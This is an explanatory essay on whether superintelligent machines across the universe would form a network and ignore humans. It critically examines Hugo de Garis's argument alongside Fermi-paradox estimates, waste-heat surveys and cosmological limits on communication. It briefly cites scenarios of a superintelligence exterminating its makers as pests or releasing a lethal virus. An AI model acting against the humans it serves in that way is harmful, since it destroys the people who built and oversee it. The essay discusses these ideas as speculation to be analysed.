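# Would machine intelligences across the universe form a network, and would they take any interest in humans?

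## What is the argument, and where did it come from?

Many stars in the Milky Way are billions of years older than the Sun. If intelligent life arises easily, some of it emerged long before humanity and has had time to cross the galaxy or fill it with signals, yet astronomers have found no trace of it. This puzzle is called Fermi's question, after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked colleagues "Where is everybody?" over lunch at the Los Alamos National Laboratory in 1950, according to Universe Today's *Beyond Fermi's Paradox XI*.

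Some answers start from the possibility that the oldest civilisations are no longer biological. A species that learns to build computers may go on to build a superintelligence, a mind that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in nearly every domain, and the machines may outlast the species. *Answering Fermi's Paradox* (2001), a short essay by Hugo de Garis for the website KurzweilAI, builds on this possibility. De Garis, a former theoretical physicist who headed the Brain Builder Group at Utah State University, argued that such machines are common, that they have probably found one another and formed a network between galaxies, and that they ignore creatures like us.

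### The six steps

De Garis's argument has six steps. First, the laws of physics and chemistry are the same everywhere, so life must have started on a vast number of worlds, many of them billions of years before the solar system formed. Second, any species that can create artificial intelligence very quickly goes on to create "artilects" (his contraction of "artificial intellects"), machines trillions of trillions of trillions of times smarter than their makers. Third, the artilects leave their home planets and spread through the universe, partly to do as they please and partly to look for other artilects, which may have better technology. Fourth, they find conversation with biological creatures utterly boring, which De Garis compares to a human talking to a rock. Fifth, artilects are as common as biological species, so an artilect in search of company has better places to look than Earth.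 Sixth, in answer to Fermi, artilects make no effort to contact us because they would gain nothing from it, and even one that wanted biological company would have countless other species to choose from.

The huge number in the second step is a ratio of hardware speeds. De Garis, in a later conference paper also titled *The Artilect War*, multiplied the brain's 10^11 neurons by 10^4 connections each and by 10 bits per second for each connection, which gives 10^16 bits per second. A hand-held device that stored one bit on every atom and switched each atom in a quadrillionth of a second would process about 10^40 bits per second, and one the size of an asteroid about 10^52. The asteroid-sized device would therefore be 10^36, or a trillion trillion trillion, times as fast as the brain. De Garis himself adds the condition that neuroscience must first show how to make the device intelligent. The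 comparison with the rock also depends on how much duller a human would seem to the finished machine, which the arithmetic doesn't measure.

He predicted from the same premises that SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, would fail. SETI has mostly listened for radio signals, and a species uses radio for perhaps a few centuries before its artilects take over and turn to other things. Comparing those few centuries with billions of years, he puts the odds against catching a given species in its radio phase at tens of millions to one. But those odds apply to a single species, and if the galaxy has produced a billion of them, as his first step seems to allow, dozens should be using radio at any moment.

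De Garis mentions the network only in his last paragraph. He asks whether there is probably an intergalactic network of artilects and answers that this is "far more likely", meaning more likely than our ever hearing from them. He has just put the chance of that at virtually zero, so he is claiming very little if the phrase is taken literally. His reasons are that artilects are immortal, can go anywhere physics permits, and have had billions of years to find each other. The reasoning is quick and leaves two gaps. The six steps mostly concern this galaxy, while the conclusion extends to others, and artilects could find each other without staying in touch.

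### The hesitant version

De Garis was more careful in his book *The Artilect War* (2001). It is mainly about a war he expects on Earth between people who want to build artilects and people who want to stop them, but chapter 7 considers how artilects might live. He warns that this is like asking a mouse what humans think about. Artilects might signal to one another by electromagnetic waves, or by some phenomenon we have not discovered, and so form what he calls a "netilect". Here he claims only that, if artilects can overcome "the tyranny of cosmic distances", a vast network of them probably already covers the galaxy and perhaps the universe. He hopes they might do this through wormholes, hypothetical shortcuts through space-time, but grants that these would take exotic matter and energies far beyond human reach.

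De Garis is also less sure about the silence. In the essay, his answer to Fermi's question was that artilects ignore us as unworthy of attention, but here that is only one of five possibilities. Artilects may also be hiding from biological primitives, or a species may have to pass a technological test before the "galactic artilect club" invites it in. They may be nurturing us as farmers raise crops, or they may respect us as the kind of creature that gave rise to them and not want to shock us. He ends with "Who knows?" and does not rank the five.

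Two further passages reduce the number of artilects that might form a network. In chapter 6, de Garis supposes that most civilisations at our level have either become artilects or destroyed themselves in the attempt, but he does not say how many fall into each group. In chapter 7, he notes that an artilect storing one bit on each atom needs a spare atom for every bit it learns from another artilect. It would therefore have reason to rebuild itself at the scale of quarks, a million times smaller, where he estimates that the same volume could process a trillion trillion times as much information. Such "femtolects" might live in conditions like those near a black hole and lose interest in our thin, cold, slow world. He concedes that there may therefore not be so many ordinary artilects around the galaxy. He later took this idea further in essays discussed by Centauri Dreams (2014), proposing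 a search for intelligence inside particles instead of among the stars. This answer to Fermi differs from the one he gave in 2001 and does not require a network spread across space.

His confidence about alien machines also seems inconsistent with what he writes about machines built here. In the book's first chapter, he repeats the rock comparison and adds one to a mosquito, which we swat without thinking about how intricate it is. In the conference paper, he hopes that artilects will leave Earth and ignore "puny humans", and fears that they will exterminate us as pests. He says that nobody can be certain how an artilect would treat its makers. It is hard to see why he should be more certain about artilects built by species that nobody has seen.

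### Networks that welcome newcomers

The idea of a galactic network is older than de Garis's essay, and the earlier version was friendlier. The science writer Timothy Ferris had been thinking about interstellar networking since 1975 and described it in *The Mind's Sky* (1992), which Centauri Dreams' *Finding the Galactic Internet* (2013) quotes at length. Ferris started from the problem that most of the interesting civilisations are dead, so we can't converse with them. If a civilisation stays in communication for ten million years, about a thousandth of the galaxy's age, and civilisations have arisen at a steady rate, then only one in a thousand of those that ever lived is alive now.

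Ferris's remedy was an interstellar library built by small probes, which travel to nearby stars, mine local material, build relay stations, and send copies of themselves further out. Each station stores everything that passes through it and forwards it to the others, so a young civilisation need only reach the nearest station to read what distant or extinct ones left behind. Members could filter what they shared about themselves, according to a second Centauri Dreams article on the book. A master program, written by biological beings or by another computer, directs the system. Its instructions include searching for new communicative worlds and querying those that have gone quiet. Ferris also extended the network to other galaxies. The Kirkus review of *The Mind's Sky* describes automated stations transmitting to similar networks elsewhere.

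Ferris also had an explanation for the silence that doesn't require anyone to look down on us. In a 1999 essay he argued that nearly all the traffic would run along narrow beams between stations, which an outsider would be unlikely to cross. Our best hope would be that the network also kept some antennas broadcasting in all directions, which might now and then "bring in a fresh, naive species". But the physicist James Benford, commenting on the Centauri Dreams article, estimated that an all-sky beacon would cost ten million to a billion times as much as a narrow one designed for economy. In a PBS interview, Ferris gave a simpler reason for doubting that aliens know about us: our broadcasts have travelled less than a hundred light years.

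In *Communicating with the universe*, first published as a chapter in a 2008 book about the far future, Amara Angelica (2010) imagines a network that grows outward from Earth. A descendant of today's Internet connects the planets, then nearby stars, and over a million years becomes a "Universenet" linking new and existing civilisations. Its members would have a practical reason to listen, because the last signals of a civilisation that destroyed itself could teach others to avoid the same end. Angelica takes this idea from Eric Klien of the Lifeboat Foundation, a group concerned with human survival. She acknowledges that a reply from Alpha Centauri would take at least eight years, and that messages between clusters of galaxies would take millions of years or more. Her ways around these delays, wormholes and signals sent backwards in time, are as speculative as de Garis's.

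Ferris and Angelica describe networks that link civilisations, living or dead, and that newcomers can join, while De Garis describes a network of machines that excludes biological beings. Ferris's network is also a machine, though, and a very knowledgeable one, and it is programmed to seek out young species. This version of the idea is still current. McConnell (2015), in *SETI*, suggested that first contact might be with a network of civilisations organised much like the Internet, and the SETI Institute's *Is the Galaxy Already Connected?*, from January 2026, describes laser links that our instruments may have missed.

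### The argument in premises

De Garis runs his claims together. Set out with the unstated parts filled in, they look like this:

1. Technological life is common, and much of it is far older than ours.
2. Such life soon builds superintelligent machines.
3. The machines last for billions of years and spread beyond their home worlds.
4. They want to find others of their kind.
5. Distance does not stop them from finding one another and staying in touch.
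6. So a network of machine intelligences probably exists.
7. A superintelligent machine takes an interest only in minds near its own level.
8. Humans are far below that level, and nothing else about us would give such a machine a reason to deal with us.
9. So any such machines ignore us.

Premises 1 to 5 lead to the conclusion that the machines form a network, and premises 7 and 8 lead to a separate conclusion, that they are indifferent to humans. Either conclusion could be true without the other. Ferris describes a network that takes an interest in newcomers, but the galaxy might instead hold a few machines that are too far apart to keep in touch and don't care that we exist. The network also doesn't help explain the silence, because machines that ignore us would do so whether or not they talk to each other.

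The network claim is the more vulnerable of the two because all five of its premises have to be true. If each had an independent 80 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be about one in three. Premise 1 concerns how common civilisations are, which is itself much disputed.

The case for indifference depends on premise 7, which infers what a mind wants from how intelligent it is. Many philosophers of AI reject that inference because they accept the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Premise 7 is also hard to reconcile with premise 4. Machines that differ in age by billions of years may differ in ability as much as humans and machines do, in which case the oldest ought to find the youngest as dull as rocks. De Garis partly admits this in the book, where a femtolect surpasses an ordinary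 artilect by as much as the artilect surpasses a human, and can hardly communicate with it. He still expects the femtolect to find the artilect more interesting than it finds us. But a rule strict enough to exclude humans might well split his network into separate layers of near-equals.

### What "network" and "interest" can mean

A network of machine intelligences could mean three different things. In an exchange network, separate intelligences send one another information but do not need to share rules or goals. Hippke considers this kind of network in *Interstellar communication network* (2019), which examines how relay stations could raise data rates between distant probes and planets by orders of magnitude. This requires a coordinated signalling scheme but no other agreement. A cooperative order is a set of separate intelligences that follow common rules or honour agreements, whether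 or not they exchange messages. De Garis's club with an entrance test would be one. In a merged mind, the intelligences are so closely connected that they think and act as one agent. Angelica comes close to this idea at the end, where she quotes the writer James Gardner on a universe turned into "a vast, transcendent mind". She then says that her Universenet will link up the community that brings it about, as if a communications link and a single mind were much the same. De Garis's argument that immortal machines have had time to find each other supports an exchange network at most.

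"Interest in humans" can also mean four things. Attention is noticing or monitoring us, and implies neither contact nor kindness. Contact is sending us something we could receive and recognise. Instrumental interest is interest in us because we serve some other goal. Concern for our own sake is giving weight to human interests even when the machines gain nothing by it. De Garis's five explanations of the silence involve different kinds of interest. Machines that hide from us, or test us for admission, are paying attention. Machines that treat us as a farmer treats a crop have an instrumental interest in us. Respect for us as parents comes closest to concern for our own sake, and only the last explanation, that they ignore us, rules out all four.

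The absence of signals is direct evidence only about contact. De Garis himself imagines femtolect "matter anthropologists" who come out every few million years to check the progress of primitives like us. Such visitors could study the Earth closely without our ever receiving a message.

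## Are there likely to be other machine intelligences, and what does the silence show?

De Garis's first two premises are that technological life is common and that it soon builds superintelligent machines. Several people who study the search for extraterrestrial intelligence have argued for something close to the second premise, but their arguments don't support the first.

### Why the oldest minds might be machines

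The historian of astronomy Steven Dick (2003) makes the fullest case for other machine intelligences in *Bringing Culture to Cosmos*. He estimates that the oldest Sun-like stars formed about 12.5 billion years ago. If intelligence takes roughly another five billion years to evolve, going by Earth's history, the first minds could have appeared 7.5 billion years ago, and the first in our galaxy four or five billion years ago. He takes the minimum lifetime of a technological civilisation to be about a century, the time ours has used radio, but argues that one that learned to survive asteroid impacts and similar disasters might last for billions of years.

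Dick argues that over such a span, culture changes minds much faster than natural selection does. His "Intelligence Principle" holds that the drive to improve knowledge and intelligence is the main force in cultural evolution, and that "to the extent intelligence can be improved, it will be improved". His reasoning is partly Darwinian, in that a society that turned down the chance to become more intelligent would risk losing out to one that took it. Because the structure of the brain limits what genetic engineering can do, Dick expects artificial intelligence to take over, almost certainly within a thousand years of a civilisation's first computers. If the machines then last a billion years, only about one civilisation in a million is biological.

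That figure depends heavily on the billion years, for which there is no evidence. If the biological phase lasted a thousand years and the machine phase only ten thousand, about one civilisation in eleven would be biological. Dick also admits that there is no widely accepted theory of how cultures evolve, even on Earth, and that he is extrapolating from current trends in a single species.

Seth Shostak, an astronomer at the SETI Institute, reaches the same conclusion from timing. Gizmodo quotes him as saying that a civilisation with radio is within fifty years of computers, and probably only another fifty to a hundred from AI. In Wall's *Electronic E.T.*, a Space.com article, he says it makes no difference whether AI is developed on Earth in 2100 or 2250, because either is within a few centuries of the first radio. The argument is better without exact dates, because even a delay of several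 thousand years would be short compared with the ages Dick calculates. A signal from an old civilisation would therefore probably come from its machines.

Both arguments describe what a population of old civilisations would consist of, and both would hold even if no such population existed. Dick accepts this, and notes that the physicist Frank Tipler, who concluded that extraterrestrials do not exist, had to conclude the same about their machines.

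### The odds that we are alone

Estimates of how many civilisations there are usually start from the Drake equation:

N = R* × fp × ne × fl × fi × fc × L

N is the number of civilisations in our galaxy that we could detect. R* is the number of stars that form each year, fp is the fraction of stars with planets, and ne is the number of habitable planets in each such system. The next three terms are the fraction of those planets that develop life, the fraction of living planets that develop intelligence, and the fraction of intelligent species that become detectable. L is the number of years they remain detectable. Most people who use the equation multiply together a single best guess for each term.

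Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, showed how badly using a single estimate for each unknown can mislead. In their toy example, the chance that intelligence arises at a given star is the product of nine unknown factors. Each factor could be anything from 0 to 0.2, with every value equally likely. Someone who uses the average, 0.1, for all nine gets a chance of one in a billion per star. In a galaxy of 100 billion stars, that means 100 civilisations on average, and the chance of finding none is about 4 in 10^44. But if the factors are drawn at random from their ranges, the galaxy is empty about 21 per cent of the time, because a few low draws can reduce the product by a factor of hundreds. Using only the averages leaves out those cases and makes an empty galaxy seem paradoxical.

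They applied the method to the real equation in two ways. First they recombined the guesses other researchers had published for each factor, which gave a 30 per cent chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 10 per cent chance that we are alone in the observable universe. Then they used their own ranges, based on current scientific knowledge, which raised those chances to 52 per cent and 38 per cent. The median number of civilisations per galaxy was 0.32, but the average was 27 million because the galaxy is crowded in some of the cases that fit present knowledge.

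This result depends mostly on the estimate of how often life begins. Sandberg and colleagues centred that estimate on one origin per habitable planet, which is generous, but gave it a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. Half the probability therefore falls on life starting on most suitable planets, while much of the rest falls on rates so low that life would hardly ever start anywhere. They chose this wide spread because nobody knows how much of a young planet has the right chemistry, or whether the first self-copying molecules had to assemble by chance. Even with every other factor set to the most optimistic value in the literature, they found a 41 per cent chance that we are alone in the galaxy.

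Fifty orders of magnitude may seem excessive, and the exact percentages shouldn't carry much weight. Evidence that life had started twice independently in the solar system would rule out most of the pessimistic cases, but De Garis offers none. He relies on the laws of nature being uniform, which means only that the odds of life starting are the same on every similar planet, whether they are one in ten or one in 10^50. Life's early appearance on Earth is also weak evidence that life is common, since anyone able to ask the question must live on a planet where life appeared.

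### From technology to superintelligence

The argument depends on whether artilects are possible, whether most species with the necessary technology build them, and whether anything survives the attempt. How fast a species gets from its first AI to artilects hardly matters over billions of years.

Some scientists think machines can become only as smart as their designers, a view noted in Smithsonian Magazine's report on Shostak's argument. Dick disagrees but does not prove his view, and he expects the case for it to grow stronger as research continues. He also considers that a society might refuse, for moral reasons, to build its own replacements. He thinks such refusals would give way in the long run, but that follows only if the Intelligence Principle is true.

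Humanity is the only known example of a species developing machine intelligence, and the process is unfinished. Tipler predicted in 1994, according to Dick, that a machine as intelligent as a human was "thirty-odd years" away, which would be about now. By late 2026 AI systems were gaining abilities fast and doing a growing share of the research in the laboratories that build them. But Anthropic's system card of September 2026, a safety report published with a model, found no sustained AI-caused doubling in the pace of progress. Forecasts of when machines will overtake humans still differ by decades. This record makes de Garis's second step easier to believe than it was in 2001, but one unfinished example is weak evidence about what other species do.

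In *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (2024), the radio astronomer Michael Garrett considers how long such civilisations survive. A great filter is a barrier that stops nearly all life from becoming widespread and visible. Centauri Dreams' *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?* (2024) credits the term to the economist Robin Hanson. Garrett argues that AI advances much faster than space travel, so a civilisation develops superintelligence while it still lives on one planet and has no refuge. Rival groups might hand their weapons to AI systems and start a nuclear war, or a superintelligence might find its makers a nuisance and release a lethal virus. He concludes that a technical civilisation typically lasts only 100 to 200 years.

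He then puts this lifetime, L, into the Drake equation. The astronomical factors multiply to about 0.1 per year. He uses another 0.1 for life, intelligence and technology combined, which he says is highly optimistic because biologists suggest values many orders of magnitude smaller. The number of radio-using civilisations in the galaxy at any one time is then about 0.01 × L, or one or two if L is 100 to 200 years. With so few, it would be no surprise that we haven't heard from them.

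But the same formula means that a new civilisation appears every century. If that rate had held for the four or five billion years that Dick allows, the galaxy would have produced 40 to 50 million civilisations. If only one in a hundred survived its own AI, several hundred thousand would have lasted. Sandberg and colleagues argue more generally that a filter that destroyed 99 per cent of civilisations would do little to explain the silence.

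Garrett's two disasters also have different consequences. A nuclear war might destroy both the makers and their machines, but a virus released by a superintelligence would kill only the makers. Garrett writes that machine civilisations would be well suited to spread through the galaxy, and since we see none, he argues that something must stop them too. But if the silence means that something is rare, it is probably life. When Sandberg and colleagues revised their estimates to take account of the silence, the median for the fraction of planets that develop life fell by a factor of between 7 and 10^37, depending on which evidence they used. The median lifetime of a civilisation fell by a factor of two at most. We therefore learn little from the silence about whether AI kills civilisations.

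### Missing messages and missing engineering

The lack of messages to us needs little explaining, though the indifference that de Garis describes could certainly explain it. The galaxy is about 100,000 light years across, and Sandberg and colleagues cite an estimate that someone with equipment like ours could pick up humanity's ordinary transmissions only from within about 59 light years. Their calculations show that a failed search of nearby stars tells us little compared with the absence of anything built on a large scale.

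| Evidence taken into account | Chance we are alone in the galaxy | Chance we are alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 38% |
| No civilisation at 1,000 stars searched | 53% | 39% |
| No civilisation within 59 light years | 57% | 42% |
| No galaxy-wide civilisation in about 100,000 galaxies | 66% | 54% |
| No interstellar civilisation has settled our part of the galaxy | 99.6% | 85% |

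The last two rows depend on further assumptions. The figures for galaxy-wide civilisations are based on an even chance that such civilisations are technically possible, and a one per cent chance that an intelligent species becomes one. The settlement figures are based on the assumption that long-lived civilisations spread and stay.

Indifference does not help explain these last two rows. A machine with no interest in us would still need energy and materials, and if it built on a large scale, we might see the results whether or not it wanted us to. It would also have no reason to spare the solar system. Machines that deliberately left us alone, as in the zoo hypothesis, or that hid or lay dormant, could explain why we see nothing. But that would involve restraint, whereas de Garis's answer is that the machines don't think about us at all.

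Any explanation of the silence based on what aliens want must also hold for all of them. In *Waiting for Skynet*, the astronomer Jeff Hester (2016) describes machines that turn any raw material into copies of themselves. They could live on ordinary asteroids, and would not have to be typical of their makers. An irresponsible individual might release them for fun, and "you only need one to get the ball rolling". Hester argues that evolution applies to machines as well, so the kind that copies itself most would fill the galaxy, whatever most machines prefer.

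Sandberg and colleagues describe the same difficulty in terms of probability. If each civilisation has a separate chance of going unnoticed, then even if that chance is high, we will notice at least one if there are enough of them. The silence is easy to explain only if a common cause keeps all of them out of sight, such as a physical limit that makes galactic engineering impossible, and boredom with humans is not such a cause.

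### A model of fast expansion

*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) models "loud" civilisations, which expand fast, last long and visibly change the regions they control. "Quiet" civilisations fail to do at least one of these things. The model applies whether or not the expanding civilisations are machines, and it depends little on their motives. If even a few civilisations keep expanding, they end up with most of the territory.

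The model tries to explain why humanity seems to have appeared so early. Suppose that life must pass several hard steps before it can produce a civilisation, each so unlikely that on most planets it would not happen in the time available. The chance of passing n such steps rises with the nth power of the time. With six steps, the middle estimate of Hanson and colleagues, a planet that stays habitable for ten times as long has a million times the chance. Most stars will outlive the Sun, some by a factor of about two thousand, so nearly all advanced life should appear long after today. Hanson and colleagues suggest that we appeared early because loud civilisations will soon fill the universe, and a species like ours can arise only in a place they haven't reached.

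They then estimate how fast the expansion must be. In their simulations, a visible region under alien control usually looks far larger than the full Moon. We would probably see such regions if the expanders moved slowly, but we see none. If they travel at close to the speed of light, they arrive soon after the first light from their expansion, so nearly everyone who could see them has already been overrun. Hanson and colleagues conclude that loud civilisations expand at more than half the speed of light, already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe, and could meet our descendants in 200 million to 2 billion years.

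These numbers depend on the model. The model used the empty sky as data, so the empty sky can't also count as confirmation of it. The puzzle disappears if there were only one or two hard steps and planets of small, long-lived stars can't support advanced life. Hanson and colleagues reply that this objection assumes life must follow a path much like Earth's, when it might also arise on ocean worlds, for example.

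Still, the model shows how the universe could contain many powerful civilisations and look empty from here, even if none of them had any opinion about humans. Each would eventually control between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, so a single civilisation could form an intergalactic network, and we would be outside it because it hadn't reached us yet.

The model gives much less support to the idea of a galaxy full of artilects. If loud civilisations develop out of quiet ones, there must be more than 10,000 quiet civilisations for every loud one before we should expect even one other quiet civilisation to have ever existed in the Milky Way. For us to expect one here now, the ratio must exceed ten million if each lasts a million years. On this model, de Garis's artilects can't be both common in this galaxy and inclined to spread, because some should then have reached us long ago.

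### Looking for waste heat

Astronomers can check other galaxies for large-scale engineering. A civilisation could surround a star with a swarm of solar collectors, called a Dyson sphere although it need not be a solid shell. The collectors would dim the star and release the energy they used as heat, which shows up as infrared light. The civilisation would give off this heat even if it ignored us. If it built such swarms across a galaxy, it would be Type III on the scale of the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev, which ranks civilisations by the energy they use.

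The largest general survey, *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. III* (Griffith, Wright and colleagues, 2015), covered about 100,000 galaxies observed with the WISE space telescope. It found none in which a civilisation was turning more than 85 per cent of the starlight into waste heat. That limit would drop to 50 per cent if the infrared light from the 50 most suspicious galaxies proved to have natural sources. The method was crude because it relied on infrared colours, and warm dust can look much like warm machinery.

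Curtis, Rowland and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two in the fifth paper in the series, *When Galaxies Glow with Industry*. They modelled the stars, dust and central black hole of 129 nearby galaxies, using measurements in 24 bands from the ultraviolet to the infrared. A swarm has to remove as much starlight as it gives back in heat, and a model of the whole spectrum can test for that. To find out which swarms they could detect, they added the effects of imaginary swarms to the real data in 1,419 trials. In elliptical galaxies, which are mostly old and have little dust, they detected half the swarms that used 4 to 5 per cent of the starlight. In dusty spirals like the Milky Way, the figure was about 20 per cent. None of the 129 galaxies needed a swarm to explain its light.

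Curtis and colleagues describe two other searches, by Brian Lacki in 2016 and by Huang and colleagues in 2026. The four searches differ greatly in what they could have found.

| Search | Galaxies | Limit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Griffith and colleagues | about 100,000 | none above 85% of starlight | hard to tell waste heat from dust |
| Lacki | about 3 million | no fully enclosed galaxies | covers only very cold, complete enclosures |
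| Huang and colleagues | about 20,000 | typically below 1.7–2.9% of starlight | leaves out galaxies whose infrared colours resemble those of active black holes or bursts of star formation, and cannot identify a candidate |
| Curtis and colleagues | 129 | none found; sensitive to about 4–5% in ellipticals and 20% in spirals | small sample |

The newest search covered only 129 galaxies, too few to show much about how common modest swarms are. Its result implies, with 95 per cent confidence, that fewer than 2.6 per cent of galaxies contain swarms that use a quarter of the starlight. For swarms that use 5 per cent of the starlight, the upper limit rises to 14.6 per cent.

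Curtis and colleagues point out that settlers moving at between a thousandth and a hundredth of the speed of light would cross a galaxy in 1 to 100 million years. That is a short time in the life of a galaxy, so we are unlikely to have caught many of these galaxies while their civilisations were still spreading. Nearly every galaxy should be either unsettled or fully settled, and the surveys have found no fully settled galaxy whose civilisation uses most of its starlight.

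### Networks the searches would have missed

*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that the failure to find Type III civilisations does not rule out machines that expand quietly. On this view, searching for alien objects in our solar system, or for weak signs of technology elsewhere, is more likely to succeed than searching for engineered galaxies.

The surveys could certainly miss a great deal. Humanity's solar panels in space collect about one part in 10^19 of the Sun's output, and Curtis and colleagues estimate that searches like theirs detect only energy use some 20 orders of magnitude beyond ours. Astronomers in the Large Magellanic Cloud, a small neighbouring galaxy, could not confidently detect us with the same method until we had enclosed the equivalent of every star within 16 to 33 light years of the Sun. A galaxy-wide exchange network of small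 relay stations, like the one Ferris imagined, might use far less energy than that. The surveys would also have missed a network whose members used a few per cent of the light in a spiral galaxy, or whose machinery ran below about 100 kelvin and was too sparse to enclose the galaxy.

Searches for swarms could also miss machines at the centres of galaxies. Shostak suggests that machines would move to places with plenty of energy, such as these centres, and that we might intercept their messages by watching the lines between two such places. But the dust around a feeding black hole glows much as a swarm would. In the galaxy M77, Curtis and colleagues' model at first attributed 18 per cent of the starlight to a swarm. When they masked the centre, the figure fell to 10 per cent, which is not clearly different from zero. For galaxies with dusty, active centres like this one, they can rule out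 only swarms that use more than about 50 to 70 per cent of the starlight, so they could easily have missed a large machine civilisation around a central black hole.

So an exchange network that uses little energy is compatible with everything astronomers have seen. But its members would have to keep their energy use low for billions of years, and so would any descendants or rivals that broke away from them. De Garis gives no reason why his artilects would limit their energy use.

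## Could minds separated by light-years form a network at all?

A network that uses little energy could have escaped every survey for waste heat, but its members would still have to wait for one another's messages. Nothing travels faster than light, so no amount of intelligence can make the wait shorter than the time light takes to cross the distance. The nearest star after the Sun, Proxima Centauri, is about 4.24 light years away, and the nearest large galaxy, Andromeda, is 2.52 million light years away, according to the magazine *Lightspeed*.

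### Waiting for an answer

A machine that thinks a million times as fast as a human would also experience a million times as much waiting.

| Distance | Shortest wait for a reply | The same wait for a mind a million times faster than ours |
|---|---|---|
| The other side of the Earth | just under 0.1 seconds | about a day |
| The Sun | 16 minutes | 30 years |
| Proxima Centauri | 8.5 years | 8.5 million years |
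| One edge of the Milky Way to the other | 200,000 years | 200 billion years |
| Andromeda | 5 million years | 5 trillion years |

The factor of a million is only an illustration, and it is much smaller than the ratios in de Garis's arithmetic. Even at that factor, a fast machine that asked its nearest neighbour a question would wait, by its own clock, longer than the human genus has existed. By then it might have solved the problem, forgotten it, or turned into a very different mind. The delay also affects how much better other machines would be as company than humans.

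However, Hippke (2019) points out in *Interstellar communication network. I. Overview and assumptions* that a mind on a computer can slow its own clock while it waits for a reply, or hibernate so that the reply seems to arrive at once. He adds that such a mind could send itself as data and experience no journey. But the rest of the world would carry on at its usual pace, so a machine that hibernated for 200,000 years would wake up far behind any rival that had stayed awake.

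The members could also share archives instead of holding conversations. Hippke, borrowing an example from Ferris, points out that if someone had invented the internet three thousand years ago, we could watch the plays of Sophocles and a documentary about the eruption of Vesuvius. Most of us would probably prefer that to exchanging short texts with the ancient world. An archive is just as useful when whoever wrote it is a hundred thousand light years away or dead, so the delays in the table rule out conversation at much shorter distances than they rule out a network.

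### Galaxies that no signal can reach

A patient enough machine could wait for a signal to cross any fixed distance, but the distances between far-off galaxies are growing. The philosopher Toby Ord, who has written with Sandberg on the Fermi paradox, works out the consequences in *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021). In the standard cosmological model he uses, constant dark energy makes the expansion of space accelerate until lengths double every 12 billion years. Light sent today towards a very distant galaxy will never arrive, because the space ahead of it stretches too fast.

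The event horizon is the boundary between the galaxies that such a signal can eventually reach and those it can't. It is now 16.5 billion light years away, measured in today's distances. Ord estimates that it encloses about 20 billion of the roughly 400 billion galaxies in the observable universe. We can see the other 95 per cent because their light set out long ago, when they were much closer, but nothing we send now will ever reach them.

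The limit for a two-way exchange is even tighter, because the reply has to make it back. Halving the distance to the horizon gives 8.2 billion light years, and a sphere of that radius is the largest region in which every point can reach every other. It contains about 2 billion galaxies, or half a per cent of those we can see. Relay stations can't extend this region, because a relayed message travels no faster than any other. Overlapping networks might form a chain across the universe, each in touch with the next, but a message sent from one end would never reach the other.

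Machines that started earlier could reach farther, because fewer galaxies had moved out of range. About three more galaxies pass out of our reach every year. A signal sent when the universe was 4.1 billion years old could reach places that are now 31 billion light years away. Light released at the Big Bang can never reach anything now more than 62.9 billion light years from its source. A single network could therefore never have spanned the whole observable universe, which is 92.8 billion light years across.

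Expansion does not pull apart structures that gravity holds together. The Milky Way belongs to the Local Group, a collection of 55 galaxies that includes Andromeda, and no member of a network inside it would ever pass beyond the horizon. Delays within the network would shrink, because the Milky Way and Andromeda are due to merge. Ord calculates that the Local Group will stay within reach of its neighbours for about 150 billion years, more than ten times the present age of the universe, which leaves nearby groups time for hundreds of questions and answers. The horizon therefore does not prevent neighbouring groups from forming a network today.

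These limits depend on how dark energy behaves. Cosmologists describe it by *w*, the ratio of its pressure to its energy density, which is −1 if dark energy is constant. The estimates Ord relied on put *w* within about 10 per cent of −1. Any value between −1 and −1/3 gives roughly similar limits. Above −1/3 there would be no horizon, and a signal could eventually pass any number of galaxies. Below −1, the expansion would eventually tear apart galaxies, planets and atoms. A universe without a horizon would suit de Garis's network better in principle, but replies from distant galaxies would still take billions of years.

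### Have they had time to meet?

De Garis argued that immortal machines have had billions of years to find each other. Estimated travel times within one galaxy support his argument. Hippke describes thin sails that could reach one per cent of the speed of light, and slow down again, using only starlight and magnetic fields. At that speed, a probe would cross the Milky Way in about 10 million years. Searching every star would take longer if the probes stopped to build copies of themselves. Hippke cites estimates of 1 million to 100 million years, while Miletić (2015), in *Extraterrestrial artificial intelligences and humanity's cosmic future*, quotes a figure of 300 million from the physicist Frank Tipler. Even the longest estimate is less than a tenth of the four or five billion years that Dick allows for intelligence in our galaxy.

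A single determined civilisation could therefore find all the others in its galaxy, unless they were hiding. But if they all stayed at home and only listened, even a thousand immortal machines in the same galaxy might never learn of one another.

A network would also need reliable hardware. Voyager 2 was still working after 42 years, but at its speed it would need about 75,000 years to reach the nearest star. Hippke thinks it plausible that better probes could last ten to a hundred times as long as Voyager has, long enough for a trip of a thousand years or so. Probes could search the galaxy in hops of that length, with repairs at each stop.

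A probe would have few places to stop between galaxies. Andromeda is 250 million years away at one per cent of light speed, and a probe slower than about 0.2 per cent of light speed could not escape the Milky Way. Ord notes that an intergalactic craft would have to survive for millions of years in empty space, then brake and build an outpost. Its range would also be proportional to its speed, so a craft that kept up one per cent of light speed indefinitely could reach only about 165 million light years, compared with 16.5 billion for light. Immortal machines could easily have met within a galaxy, but meeting between galaxies would require much better engineering.

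The easier the search is, the harder it is to explain why no probe seems to have come here. Miletić replies that we have only begun to explore our solar system, and that a probe might stay hidden in it until we meet some condition. He is right that nobody has checked, but his explanation requires the extra assumption that a probe is hiding here.

### Building the links

Suppose some machines have found one another and want to stay in touch. If each sends its messages directly to every other, doubling the distance cuts the data rate to a quarter with the same equipment. Relaying messages between neighbours is much more efficient. If nine evenly spaced stations divide a link into ten segments, each segment is a tenth as long and can carry a hundred times as much data. The chain needs ten transmitters instead of one, so for the same total power it carries ten times as much data as the direct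 link.

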